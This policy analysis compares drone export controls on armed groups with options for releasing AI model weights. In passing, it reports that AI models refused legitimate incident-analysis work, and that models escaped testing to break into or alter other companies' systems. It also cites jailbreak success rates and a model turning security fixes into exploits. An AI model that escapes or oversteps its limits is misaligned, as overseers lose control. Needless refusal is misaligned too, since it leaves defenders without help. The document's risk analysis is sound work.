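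China introduced export controls on some drones and parts in September 2023 and revised them a year later. According to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare*, drone strike events by resistance groups rose steadily after the coup, to more than 130 in January 2024. The number then fell sharply. ACLED's data suggest that the export controls and the army's new jammers both contributed substantially to the fall.

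An analyst interviewed by DW said China's controls may have slowed the groups' buying but "certainly didn't stop it", because there were so many suppliers and the supply chains were so long. Later events support this. Stratsea reports that the Kachin Independence Army brought down a military helicopter with a drone in May 2025, and that someone attempted a drone strike on an airport in the same region in February 2026. Myanmar Peace Monitor's *Junta Drone Strikes Continue to Rise Across Myanmar* (2026) attributes 12 drone strike events to resistance forces and 40 to the army up to 25 February.

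The fall in attacks has several other possible causes. A large rebel offensive in the north-east was ending in January 2024, and a ceasefire there that month would have reduced strikes even if drones had stayed cheap. The army was also becoming stronger. The BBC's *Myanmar's army is taking back territory with relentless air strikes* reports that more than 60,000 people joined it, and that its near-constant drone attacks killed many resistance fighters and forced others to retreat. The groups may have lost pilots as well as suppliers. Because ACLED counts strikes during fighting as battles, a change of tactics could also explain part of the fall.

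Researchers could separate these causes better with data on prices and delivery times. If the controls mattered, both should have risen soon after each new rule, and groups that relied on Chinese traders should have been affected more than groups with other supply routes. If jammers mattered more, groups should have lost a larger share of the drones they launched, regardless of what they paid for them.

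The controls also affected the two sides unequally. *Too Little, Too Late* (Abuza and Aung, 2025) describes Chinese military aid to Myanmar's army that ranged from jets to uncrewed systems. A ban on buying drones for military use has little effect on an army that can get them from a government, but it forces the army's opponents to find other sellers. Counting only rebel attacks could make such a control look successful even if it helped the army bomb more people.

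China is in a better position than any other country to restrict drones. ASIS International's *DJI Ban Ramifications in United States* reports that speakers at an American law conference in November 2025 said China still dominated the market for drones and parts, and that competitive alternatives would take time to build. If China could only slow purchases across its own border, other governments should not expect to prevent them with export rules alone.

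### Tracing and sanctions

Tracing captured parts is a good way to find sellers who need to ask more questions. After investigators contacted one chemical distributor, it began recording which customer bought each batch. But the results come late. Conflict Armament Research published its findings in December 2020, more than three years after the bombing peaked.

Sanctions can take effect faster, but they mainly affect people who need access to the sanctioning country's banks or customers. One of the quadcopters recovered in Iraq came from a Lebanese distributor that the US Treasury had sanctioned in November 2015, alleging that it bought equipment for Hezbollah. The sanctions may have hurt the distributor's business in other ways, but its records show that it sold the consumer drone to an Iraqi company 11 days later and was still selling drones the following March. The distributor's chief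 executive denies any link to Hezbollah, and the Iraqi company denies the purchase. Investigators found no connection between the American allegations and the Islamic State's purchases.

### Plots away from war zones

The Lowy Institute's March 2026 brief says that violent plots involving drones have "increased sharply over the past five years". It gives no total, dataset or rule for what counts as a plot. Its evidence is a list of cases from news reports and earlier studies, including two plots that American authorities stopped in 2024, a plot against elected officials in Belgium in October 2025, and the arrest of seven people in Queensland in November 2025.

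The brief describes 12 such cases, seven of them from 2021 or later. That is consistent with a rise, but the list mixes assassination attempts abroad with domestic plots, and in at least two cases the attacker used a drone only to observe the target. Recent cases are also easier to find, and police who expect drones are more likely to notice them. Measuring the trend reliably would require a fixed definition, a search that covered every year equally, and a separate count of plots in which the drone was meant to be the weapon. A rise is still plausible, given how quickly armed groups elsewhere have adopted drones.

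According to the brief, domestic extremists' attempts "have so far fallen short", although they could buy the same aircraft as insurgents. Police stopped several of the plots before anyone flew a drone. A plot may therefore have failed because of good policing, poor skill or difficulty in getting the other components, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of controls on the drone itself.

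### Which effects the evidence supports

| Effect | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | China's rules appear to have slowed purchases in Myanmar, and arrests forced one Islamic State network to rebuild | Any measurement of how long the delays lasted |
| Higher cost | Longer supply chains and extra middlemen usually cost more | Prices before and after a control |
| Lower quality | Some groups built drones or components themselves | Proof that controls, and not a wish for longer range or independence, made them do it |
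| Prevention | Suppliers abandoned one specialised Islamic State project | A case in which controls on parts alone stopped a well-organised group from using ordinary quadcopters |

The best-supported effect of the controls is that they delayed armed groups, although nobody has shown that the delay lasted long. They probably also raised costs, which matters because armed groups keep losing drones. The quadcopters that Conflict Armament Research traced through Lebanon and Singapore cost between $1,000 and $1,500 each. If a control raised the price from $1,000 to $1,500, a group with a hypothetical budget of $30,000 a month could buy 20 instead of 30, unless it found more money.

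A home-built drone may be worse than one from a shop, but the Islamic State preferred its own fixed-wing aircraft for some longer flights, and Houthi drones can fly much further than a consumer quadcopter. A group that starts making its own parts can end up with a better weapon and depend less on suppliers. Regulators should treat this as a possible drawback of controlling parts, especially if the group already has workshops and engineers.

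### Groups that gave up

These cases come mostly from groups that succeeded. Suppose a control affects 100 groups, of which 60 give up on drones and 40 find substitutes. Researchers who later study drone attacks will find only the 40. They could easily conclude that every group adapts, although the control stopped more than half. ACLED's total of 469 groups likewise omits those that wanted drones and failed to get them.

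Captured weapons are also a selective sample because they exclude failed attempts to get parts, such as a quadcopter that a shopkeeper refused to sell. Evidence of abandoned projects is therefore especially valuable. Investigators learned about the unfinished aircraft-tracking system and the jet engine in Mosul only because the group lost its territory and suppliers kept their correspondence. Court records of foiled plots can also help, as can interviews with former members about what they tried and failed to get.

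This bias means that controls have probably prevented more attempts than the published cases suggest, but it gives no reason to think they prevented most. The steep rise in the number of groups with drones is hard to reconcile with very effective controls, though it might have been steeper without them.

### Territory, money and training

Parts may have mattered less than everything else a group needed. Rassler calls the Islamic State's control of territory a "critical enabling factor", but Conflict Armament Research says that the supply chains it studied did not rely on territory or captured goods. These findings are compatible because the group could order goods from abroad without owning a factory, but still needed somewhere to assemble weapons, train pilots and recover from losses. Once it had lost those places, the ability to order more quadcopters was much less useful.

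Other groups show a similar pattern. Dass also links the development of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's drones to what the group controlled. ACLED says the growing military abilities of JNIM and another jihadist group reflect more fighters, more varied income and better access to weapons, as well as new technology. The Guardian reports 16 drone incidents involving the Islamic State's West Africa branch since 2014, ten of them attacks, compared with more than 100 cases involving JNIM in three years. Consumer drones are easy to get in the region where both groups operate, so the supply of aircraft probably doesn't explain the difference.

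But a component that everyone can buy can't explain why one group does better than another, even if every group needs it. Drones became cheap and capable almost everywhere at once, which helps explain why so many groups adopted them after 2020. Territory, money and training help explain which groups used them well. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect little from a control that leaves parts on sale in most shops, but it doesn't show that a much tighter control would fail.

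The United States launched a $700 million programme to counter small drones, while the Islamic State was spending thousands of dollars a month on drone equipment. Far less is known about what governments spent on finding the group's suppliers, and Rassler argues that this work deserved more money. Trainers, workshops and bulk materials may have been better targets than quadcopters because they were harder to replace and easier to spot.

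### What carries over to software

Each group that loses its drone supplier has to find another, whereas one person's substitute for a piece of software can serve everyone. If a developer withholds a model, users are delayed until someone else publishes an equivalent, which everyone with suitable hardware can then use almost at once. The added cost largely disappears too, because copies are almost free.

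The lower quality of substitutes is more likely to last. If the best models stay private, a user may have to rely on a weaker one, much as a group without specialist suppliers had to use consumer drones. Withholding a file can prevent access to a capability only while no equivalent is public.

No-fly software resembles the refusals that developers train into models, since both are restrictions inside a product that the user holds. But DJI could tighten its restrictions after a sale because drones had to connect to the company to keep all their functions, whereas a downloaded model never has to contact its developer. DJI's reversal also points to a risk with hosted models, since a company that can add a safeguard at will can usually remove it just as easily.

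Only some of the methods for finding suppliers work for open models. A copied file has no serial number to trace. But a company that spends several months adapting a model for a client can ask who the client is, notice when the client's story changes and stop work, much like the specialists who became suspicious of the Islamic State's front company.

The effects of controls would also be harder to measure for models than for drone parts. Drone attacks leave wreckage and witnesses, yet counts for Colombia still differ by a factor of two. Someone who uses a model to plan a crime may leave no sign that they used it. If misuse seemed rare after a control was introduced, regulators would struggle to tell whether the control had worked, few people had tried, or nobody had noticed the misuse.

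Model weights can become outdated, although they don't wear out as drones do. The Myanmar resistance's drones lost some of their value when the army acquired jammers, even though the aircraft had not deteriorated. A public model that finds software flaws could similarly become less useful to attackers once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find. Withholding a stronger successor would then still limit the harm, although nobody could recall the old model. This would help much less in biology, where a new vaccine or a safer building takes far longer to put in place than a software update.

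## Deciding whether to release a model's weights

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but it can reverse a decision to withhold them. Waiting therefore makes sense if it is likely to produce useful information.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a model today would give users benefits worth 10 a month but carry a one-in-ten chance of harm worth 400, and that three months of testing would reveal the danger. If the developer waits for the tests, users lose benefits worth 30, but an expected harm of 40 is avoided, so waiting is worthwhile. If another developer is about to publish an equivalent model, waiting avoids hardly any harm, but users also lose little because they can use the other model. The decision therefore depends heavily on what tests can find and how soon an equivalent will appear.

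### Options between closed and open

With hosted access, the developer runs the model on its own computers and users send requests to it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, part of a 2024 report on open weights, describes a stricter form called structured access, which sets separate rules on who may run a model, fine-tune it or build it into other products. The developer can tighten those rules or end access at any time. Users lose some advantages of having the weights themselves. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) points out that people with the weights can keep their data private and rely on a model that no provider can alter or retire.

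A developer can also limit access to vetted users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. AISI found that the best open model it tested in summer 2026 was only level with closed models from the previous November or February. Uren (2026) was therefore premature in arguing in June that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over this restriction moot.

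By September the argument was much stronger. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also build complete attacks, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells a competing product, but an American government testing centre rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Vetting therefore gave defenders a head start of about five months.

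Delayed release, also called staged release, widens access in steps. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners two weeks before the public, although both groups got hosted access. One expert told NTIA that developers should publish weights only after a hosted version has run for long enough without substantial harm. Running a hosted version first gives a developer evidence from real use. But hosted users face filters and can lose their accounts, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to what people would do with an unrestricted copy.

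The last option is to publish a model's weights once it has passed safety tests. This option benefits users the most, but any danger the tests miss is permanent.

### How long withholding delays access

Keeping a model closed delays public access to its abilities until somebody else publishes an equal model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this delay for general ability by taking each open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

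Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the other 29 days had passed since then. A gap measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any estimate depends partly on when someone makes it.

The research group Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity alone. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report scores from Epoch's index, which combines the results of many tests. The open model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

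AISI ran its own cybersecurity tests and in July estimated a gap of four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, published in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February. The higher figure comes from simulated attacks on computer networks. In one, which has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

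The two cybersecurity estimates are closer than they seem. AISI measured the time between two release dates, while Epoch counted back from October. GLM-5.3 was public by mid-September, so counting from its release would make Epoch's estimate about five to six months, which is within AISI's range.

Raschka's figure is lower mainly because it concerns general ability and a newer open model. Closed models also improved unusually fast at cybersecurity in April, which left open models further behind. Epoch AI found that the gap in general ability averaged four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

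The estimated gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed closed ones by eight to ten months on private benchmarks but four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare for public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so estimates based on them may make open models look closer than they are. All the estimates also start from the day a closed model became public, so the real gap is longer if the company had the capability in-house months earlier.

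There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks as well.

Withholding a model's weights delays the release of a comparable open model by an amount that depends on who withholds them. If a closed developer does, open developers need roughly three to seven months to catch up, and hosting the model may help them, because they can distil from its answers. If the leading open developer does, the public has to wait for the next open developer to catch up. Raschka found that Moonshot's model was about three months ahead of Amazon's, but other Chinese companies may well be closer to Moonshot.

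A few months' delay helps defenders more in cybersecurity than in biology, where defences take longer to prepare. Delay also doesn't stop an equally capable open model from being cheaper to run when it arrives. One simulated network attack cost AISI about $85 to run on Anthropic's closed models and an estimated $46 on GLM-5.2. On DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model, it cost about $1.19.

### Testing the worst case

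Tests of whether an open model refuses harmful requests are weak evidence of its risk after release, because other people can modify it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore reports tests of whether a capable attacker could fine-tune the larger model to reach the company's "High" level of danger in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI also examined whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

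*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. The company assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers used OpenAI's best training methods to make one version of gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They gave the biology version a web browser and the cybersecurity version a computer terminal, and never released either one.

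The biology version improved a lot. It beat the experts' score on one set of written questions but fell short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the rest. In separate tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than an open model from DeepSeek. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. An internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" level, and OpenAI released its weights.

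This test is a much better basis for a decision than a count of refusals, but it has gaps. OpenAI's training data were limited, and its researchers didn't try restoring the biology material that the company had removed before training. They also gave no extra training to the open models they compared with gpt-oss. That probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it otherwise would have, so the error was on the side of caution. The bigger weakness is that the test covers only what OpenAI's own staff could do in 2025, while attackers can keep improving a published model for years with methods and tools that nobody had at release.

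Cost also limits testing, since a small developer can't easily spend millions modifying its model as an attacker would. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists realistic tests of modified models among the unsolved research problems. A government laboratory could run the tests for small developers, which would also mean that companies no longer evaluated their own models.

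### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can also try to make a model that has little dangerous knowledge to begin with. In *Deep Ignorance*, first released in August 2025, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered data and some on all the data, and then checked how well the effects of filtering lasted.

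The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics than the unfiltered ones and did about as well on general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) from text related to biological threats. The models learned some of it but still knew much less than the unfiltered models. *Deep Ignorance* reports that safeguards added after the main training had usually failed within a few dozen steps of such training, whereas filtering held up for as many as 10,000.

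An important weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Filtering removes knowledge from the model but leaves its ability to read and reason.

Removing only part of the training data on a topic may do very little to limit what a model learns about it. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss by about half and compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full data. It found no clear difference in biology. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, because the models also differed in other ways, but it suggests that a model can learn a topic quite well from half the usual material. A developer that reports filtering its data should therefore say how much it removed.

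In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, out of the training data. At regular intervals, they also trained the model to be worse at predicting some of the removed text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering and suppression during training |
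|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1 | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| 224 million | 1 | 1.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 521 million | 1 | 1.4 times | 13.5 times |
| 1.03 billion | 1 | 1.5 times | 20.4 times |

The benefit grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest model. But the obstacle is still small in absolute terms. The largest model needed about 2.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up, roughly a ten-thousandth of its original training data. The leading open models are hundreds of times larger, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at that scale. The suppressed models also lost some ability in ordinary biology, the subject closest to the suppressed one that Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep.

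Filtering alone looks far weaker in Glarou and Jaggi's study than in O'Brien and colleagues' study, where training on 300 million tokens didn't undo it. Glarou and Jaggi tested when a filtered model could predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one, which it may do partly by picking up vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific dangerous topics, which is more relevant to misuse, but neither study tested whether anyone could use the models to do harm.

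A developer that wants to keep the knowledge for trusted users could instead put it in a separate part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, describes a way to put subjects such as virology and cybersecurity into separate modules during a single training run. The developer could then publish the core model and offer the virology module only to vetted laboratories. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the subject out of the data. With this method, the developer wouldn't have to choose between a useful model and a safe one, or train both.

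Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. The makers of the genetic sequence model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the makers of the protein model ESM3 left many viral proteins out of the data for its open version. No one had tested how long this protection lasts until *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) set out to measure the resources needed to restore the lost ability in models of several sizes.

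All these methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. Few users need detailed virology, but breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing and repairing it. OpenAI found that gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management and trouble with tools. Developers are working to fix those weaknesses for ordinary customers, and no filter could remove the improvement without making the model worse for those customers too.

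### What governments require

NTIA considered three policies in 2024: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring. It noted that restrictions could slow safety research and push investment abroad, and that the risk would remain if other countries allowed release. Rules based on model size could also miss known harms, since the models used to make sexual images of people without their consent are relatively small.

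Monitoring was a reasonable choice when there was little evidence of serious danger, because it avoids banning useful models on speculation. But much of the evidence arrives after release. If officials find that a public model is dangerous, they can restrict its successor but not the model itself. Monitoring therefore works best if officials can test models before developers publish them.

The European Union's AI Act partly exempts open-source models. Developers who publish the weights and basic information about a model under a free licence don't have to write the technical documentation the Act requires of other developers, although they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of those models must test them,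 reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, the code puts more emphasis on safeguards before release and on warning later users about risks when a model is open, because developers can't easily monitor open models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in both the Act and the code. One obvious gap is that the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a risky model from the market, which would be effective for a hosted service, but can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

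In the United States, the Trump administration set up a safety review for advanced models in 2026. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, it covers only closed models, even though developers can't correct open-weight models after releasing them. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during testing and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would then need no review.

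Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Chinese officials want both openness and control and haven't decided how to balance them. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping said that countries should encourage open source and called for AI to remain secure and controllable. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably found the risks of recent releases acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissent would change that judgment, because the state already watches online communication closely, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. China's choice matters to every other government because most of the strongest open models are Chinese.

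### Tiered release

In *Beyond the binary*, the Centre for Future Generations proposes a tiered system in which a rigorous assessment of a model's risks would determine how openly its developer may release it. Developers would publish advanced models only if they had credible evidence that they could manage those risks, and weaker models could stay open. There is currently no shared standard, and the think tank found that some developers had detailed safety procedures while others had almost none.

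Tiers suit the range of models better than a single rule. The think tank found that among the ten most downloaded text models on one popular site in 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others. Putting them all through the same tests would make little sense.

The main disagreement with NTIA is over the burden of proof. NTIA's policy lets a developer publish unless the government shows that the risk is unacceptable, whereas a tiered system requires the developer of an advanced model to show that publication is safe enough. The tiered system's rule is better suited to a decision that nobody can reverse, but only if the tests are good enough for a safe model to pass, since the top tier becomes a ban if no amount of evidence would satisfy the assessors.

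### The dispute of 2026

In July 2026, reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument. Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, replied with a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A longer list of signatories also included Amazon, Google and OpenAI.

The letter's signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights, but they argue that a ban is the wrong response. Open models let universities and small companies build on advanced AI without paying the highest prices, and they keep customers from depending on one provider. On safety, the signatories argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models, and that outside researchers can find faults in an open model that a closed developer might miss.

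A security incident that same month supports the argument about defenders. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes how OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Investigators at Hugging Face first tried Anthropic's closed models, but those refused much of the work because analysing an attack looked too much like carrying one out. The investigators then completed the analysis with a version of GLM-5.2, an open model. Faster access for vetted defenders might also have solved the problem, but a company under attack can't wait for approval.

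Anthropic, whose models are closed, answered that it had never supported a ban on open-weight models. It calls open models without dangerous abilities a public good, and says that barring legitimate American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals from using them. It wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, along with tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

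Anthropic rejects the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Its best example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a dangerous virus from materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Anthropic would benefit if competitors that release open models had to run expensive tests, but its point about vaccines is still sound. The Hugging Face incident shows the value of open models in cybersecurity, but it isn't evidence about biology.

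MacCarthy argues that a review has no force unless the government bars the models that fail. Anthropic leaves open what should happen to models that fail. The developer of a hosted model could add safeguards and try again. Developers could also retrain some open models, but any that still failed would have to stay unpublished, so compulsory testing would in effect ban certain models.

Critics reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding users. MacCarthy answers that most people get models from well-known websites and cloud companies, which American law can reach. A ban would leave dangerous models online but make them harder to find. Like takedowns of other illegal material, it would mainly hinder casual misuse. MacCarthy accepts that foreign developers are the bigger problem and thinks only cooperation with China can solve it.

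Protecting sovereignty and preventing concentration of power are the strongest reasons to keep advanced models open even at some risk. If a few closed companies supply everyone, they can raise prices, withdraw a model that a hospital depends on, or influence their regulators. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. Most projects like these use small models that a well-designed tier system would not restrict. Concentration is a more serious worry for the most capable models, because governments and large companies will come to depend on them.

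Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes a way to reduce the conflict. If the United States gave up on open models, users elsewhere would turn to Chinese ones, which may have weaker safeguards. Hedlin wants the American government to promise developers tens of billions of dollars, to be paid only for open models that meet set standards for performance and safety. This would reward filtering and other precautions that currently bring developers no income. It wouldn't stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model, but it could make safer models good enough that most people would have no reason to choose less safe ones.

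Evidence about actual harm was still hard to interpret that autumn. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a surge of serious software vulnerabilities in October that strained security teams. More disclosures can mean more attacks, but they can also mean defenders are finding old flaws and fixing them. The count also doesn't show whether people used open or closed models to find the flaws.

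### Rules on single models

Nearly all these policies judge one model at a time, but an assembled capability also depends on everything else a person can get. Epoch AI demonstrated this in October. Its *Open-weight models* reports that researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A published fix is useful and normally harmless, and it contains no attack. The capability depended on the fix, the model and the delay before users got the update.

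A review of GLM-5.3 could have found this only if the testers had supplied the fixes. Similarly, a filtered model could pass a test of its memory but fail when someone gives it the missing documents. Jones and colleagues showed in experiments that two models together can enable misuse that neither enables alone. Testing every combination is impractical.

Testers could instead try each new model with a standard kit: a search engine, relevant public documents, the best specialised tools and the strongest open model already available. OpenAI's worst-case tests did part of this by including a browser and a terminal. Testing with the full kit would catch many existing combinations, as well as models that a size limit misses, such as a small biology model that becomes dangerous only when a general-purpose model helps a novice to use it. The EU's presumption of systemic risk depends on the computing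 power used to train a single model, so it might not cover that combination, although the Commission can classify a model as risky on other grounds.

The kit can't include components that don't exist yet. If software released later makes an open model dangerous, a regulator can't withdraw the model and has to act on something else. In the Firefox case, the most practical remedy is to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which requires no control over any model.

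A rule that assesses models one at a time also restricts only whoever publishes last. In the worked example of marginal risk, A and B would get permission because neither adds any risk before C1 or C2 is available. C1 would then be refused, even if it were the most useful and least dangerous of the three. The refusal would still prevent the harm, so it may be the right decision. But a regulator that tested early models together with components likely to appear soon could sometimes hold back a more dangerous component instead.

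## Where control remains after weights are published

Nobody can take back a published model, but its users still depend on other people for much of what they need. They run it on chips that few companies make, and many rent those chips from a cloud provider. Some download altered versions from hosting sites, which rely on payment companies. Developers often improve open models by training them on the answers of stronger ones. Many kinds of harm also require someone to buy or make something physical. Each of these dependencies meets some of the five conditions for a chokepoint but not others.

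| Point of control | Few suppliers | Poor substitutes | Harmful use recognisable | Transactions visible | Rule enforceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly | Partly |
| Cloud providers | Partly | Partly | Rarely | Mostly | Partly |
| Stronger models, for distillation | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Model-hosting sites | Partly | No | Sometimes | Yes | Partly |
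| Payment companies | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Physical steps | Varies by material | Varies by material | Often | Varies by material | Mostly |

### What it takes to run a large model

To run a model, a computer needs enough fast memory to hold its weights. Z.AI built GLM-5.4, released on 23 November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in fast memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2,300 gigabytes. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) gives a November rental price of $7.19 an hour for one B300, so all eight would cost about $58 an hour, which would deter someone acting out of boredom but not a criminal gang.

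Hardware becomes less of an obstacle as smaller models improve. Z.AI says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters, which would need about three to four times as much memory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) explains that better algorithms and model designs make AI cheaper and let it run on more kinds of device. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. The estimate is old and relied on benchmarks, which can overstate the abilities of small models. But it suggests that hardware requirements may keep a new ability from casual users for only about a year.

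Many people who use open models pay a company to run them. OpenRouter, for example, passes its customers' requests on to many models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but each of those requests went through a company that could have refused it.

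A company that sells access to an open model can filter requests and close accounts, just as the developer of a closed model can. China already regulates AI at the level of these services. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that any public-facing service there must pass a security assessment before it opens, and that companies had registered more than 700 models by the end of 2025. The same approach could work in countries that don't restrict the weights, though a determined user could still run the model on a rented server.

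Cloud companies that only rent out servers know who is paying and for how many chips, but usually not what the customer asks the model. Checking would expose the private data that a hospital, for example, runs its own model to protect. Identity checks are less intrusive. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. These checks could give investigators a name after an attack, but they wouldn't reveal what someone was doing with one rented server.

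### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, limits this. Anyone who knowingly supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if the data centre provides significant computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

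Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, counted across linked data centres. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many developers have used for training, scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. A data centre that later takes on a Chinese customer above the threshold also needs a licence. One that already has such a customer must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or face restrictions on future exports.

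The rule applies based on the customer's nationality and the amount of computing power, not on whether the training is dangerous, which would be very hard to judge from outside. That makes the rule easier to enforce, but it also restricts a Chinese company that wants to train a harmless translation model.

Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot usually makes a major release every six months and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely. Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These forecasts date from the rule's first week, and the delays could be shorter if some data centres get licences, which they may.

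Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models when it came out. Suppose its successor is equally close on release and no other developer publishes a better open model in the meantime. If the successor came out six months after K3.1 Pro, the gap between open and closed models would reach about eight months just before its release. If it came out after a year instead, the gap would reach about 14 months, and the delay would give defenders six more months to prepare. The assumption about other developers is the weaker one, because several are trying to publish the best open model.

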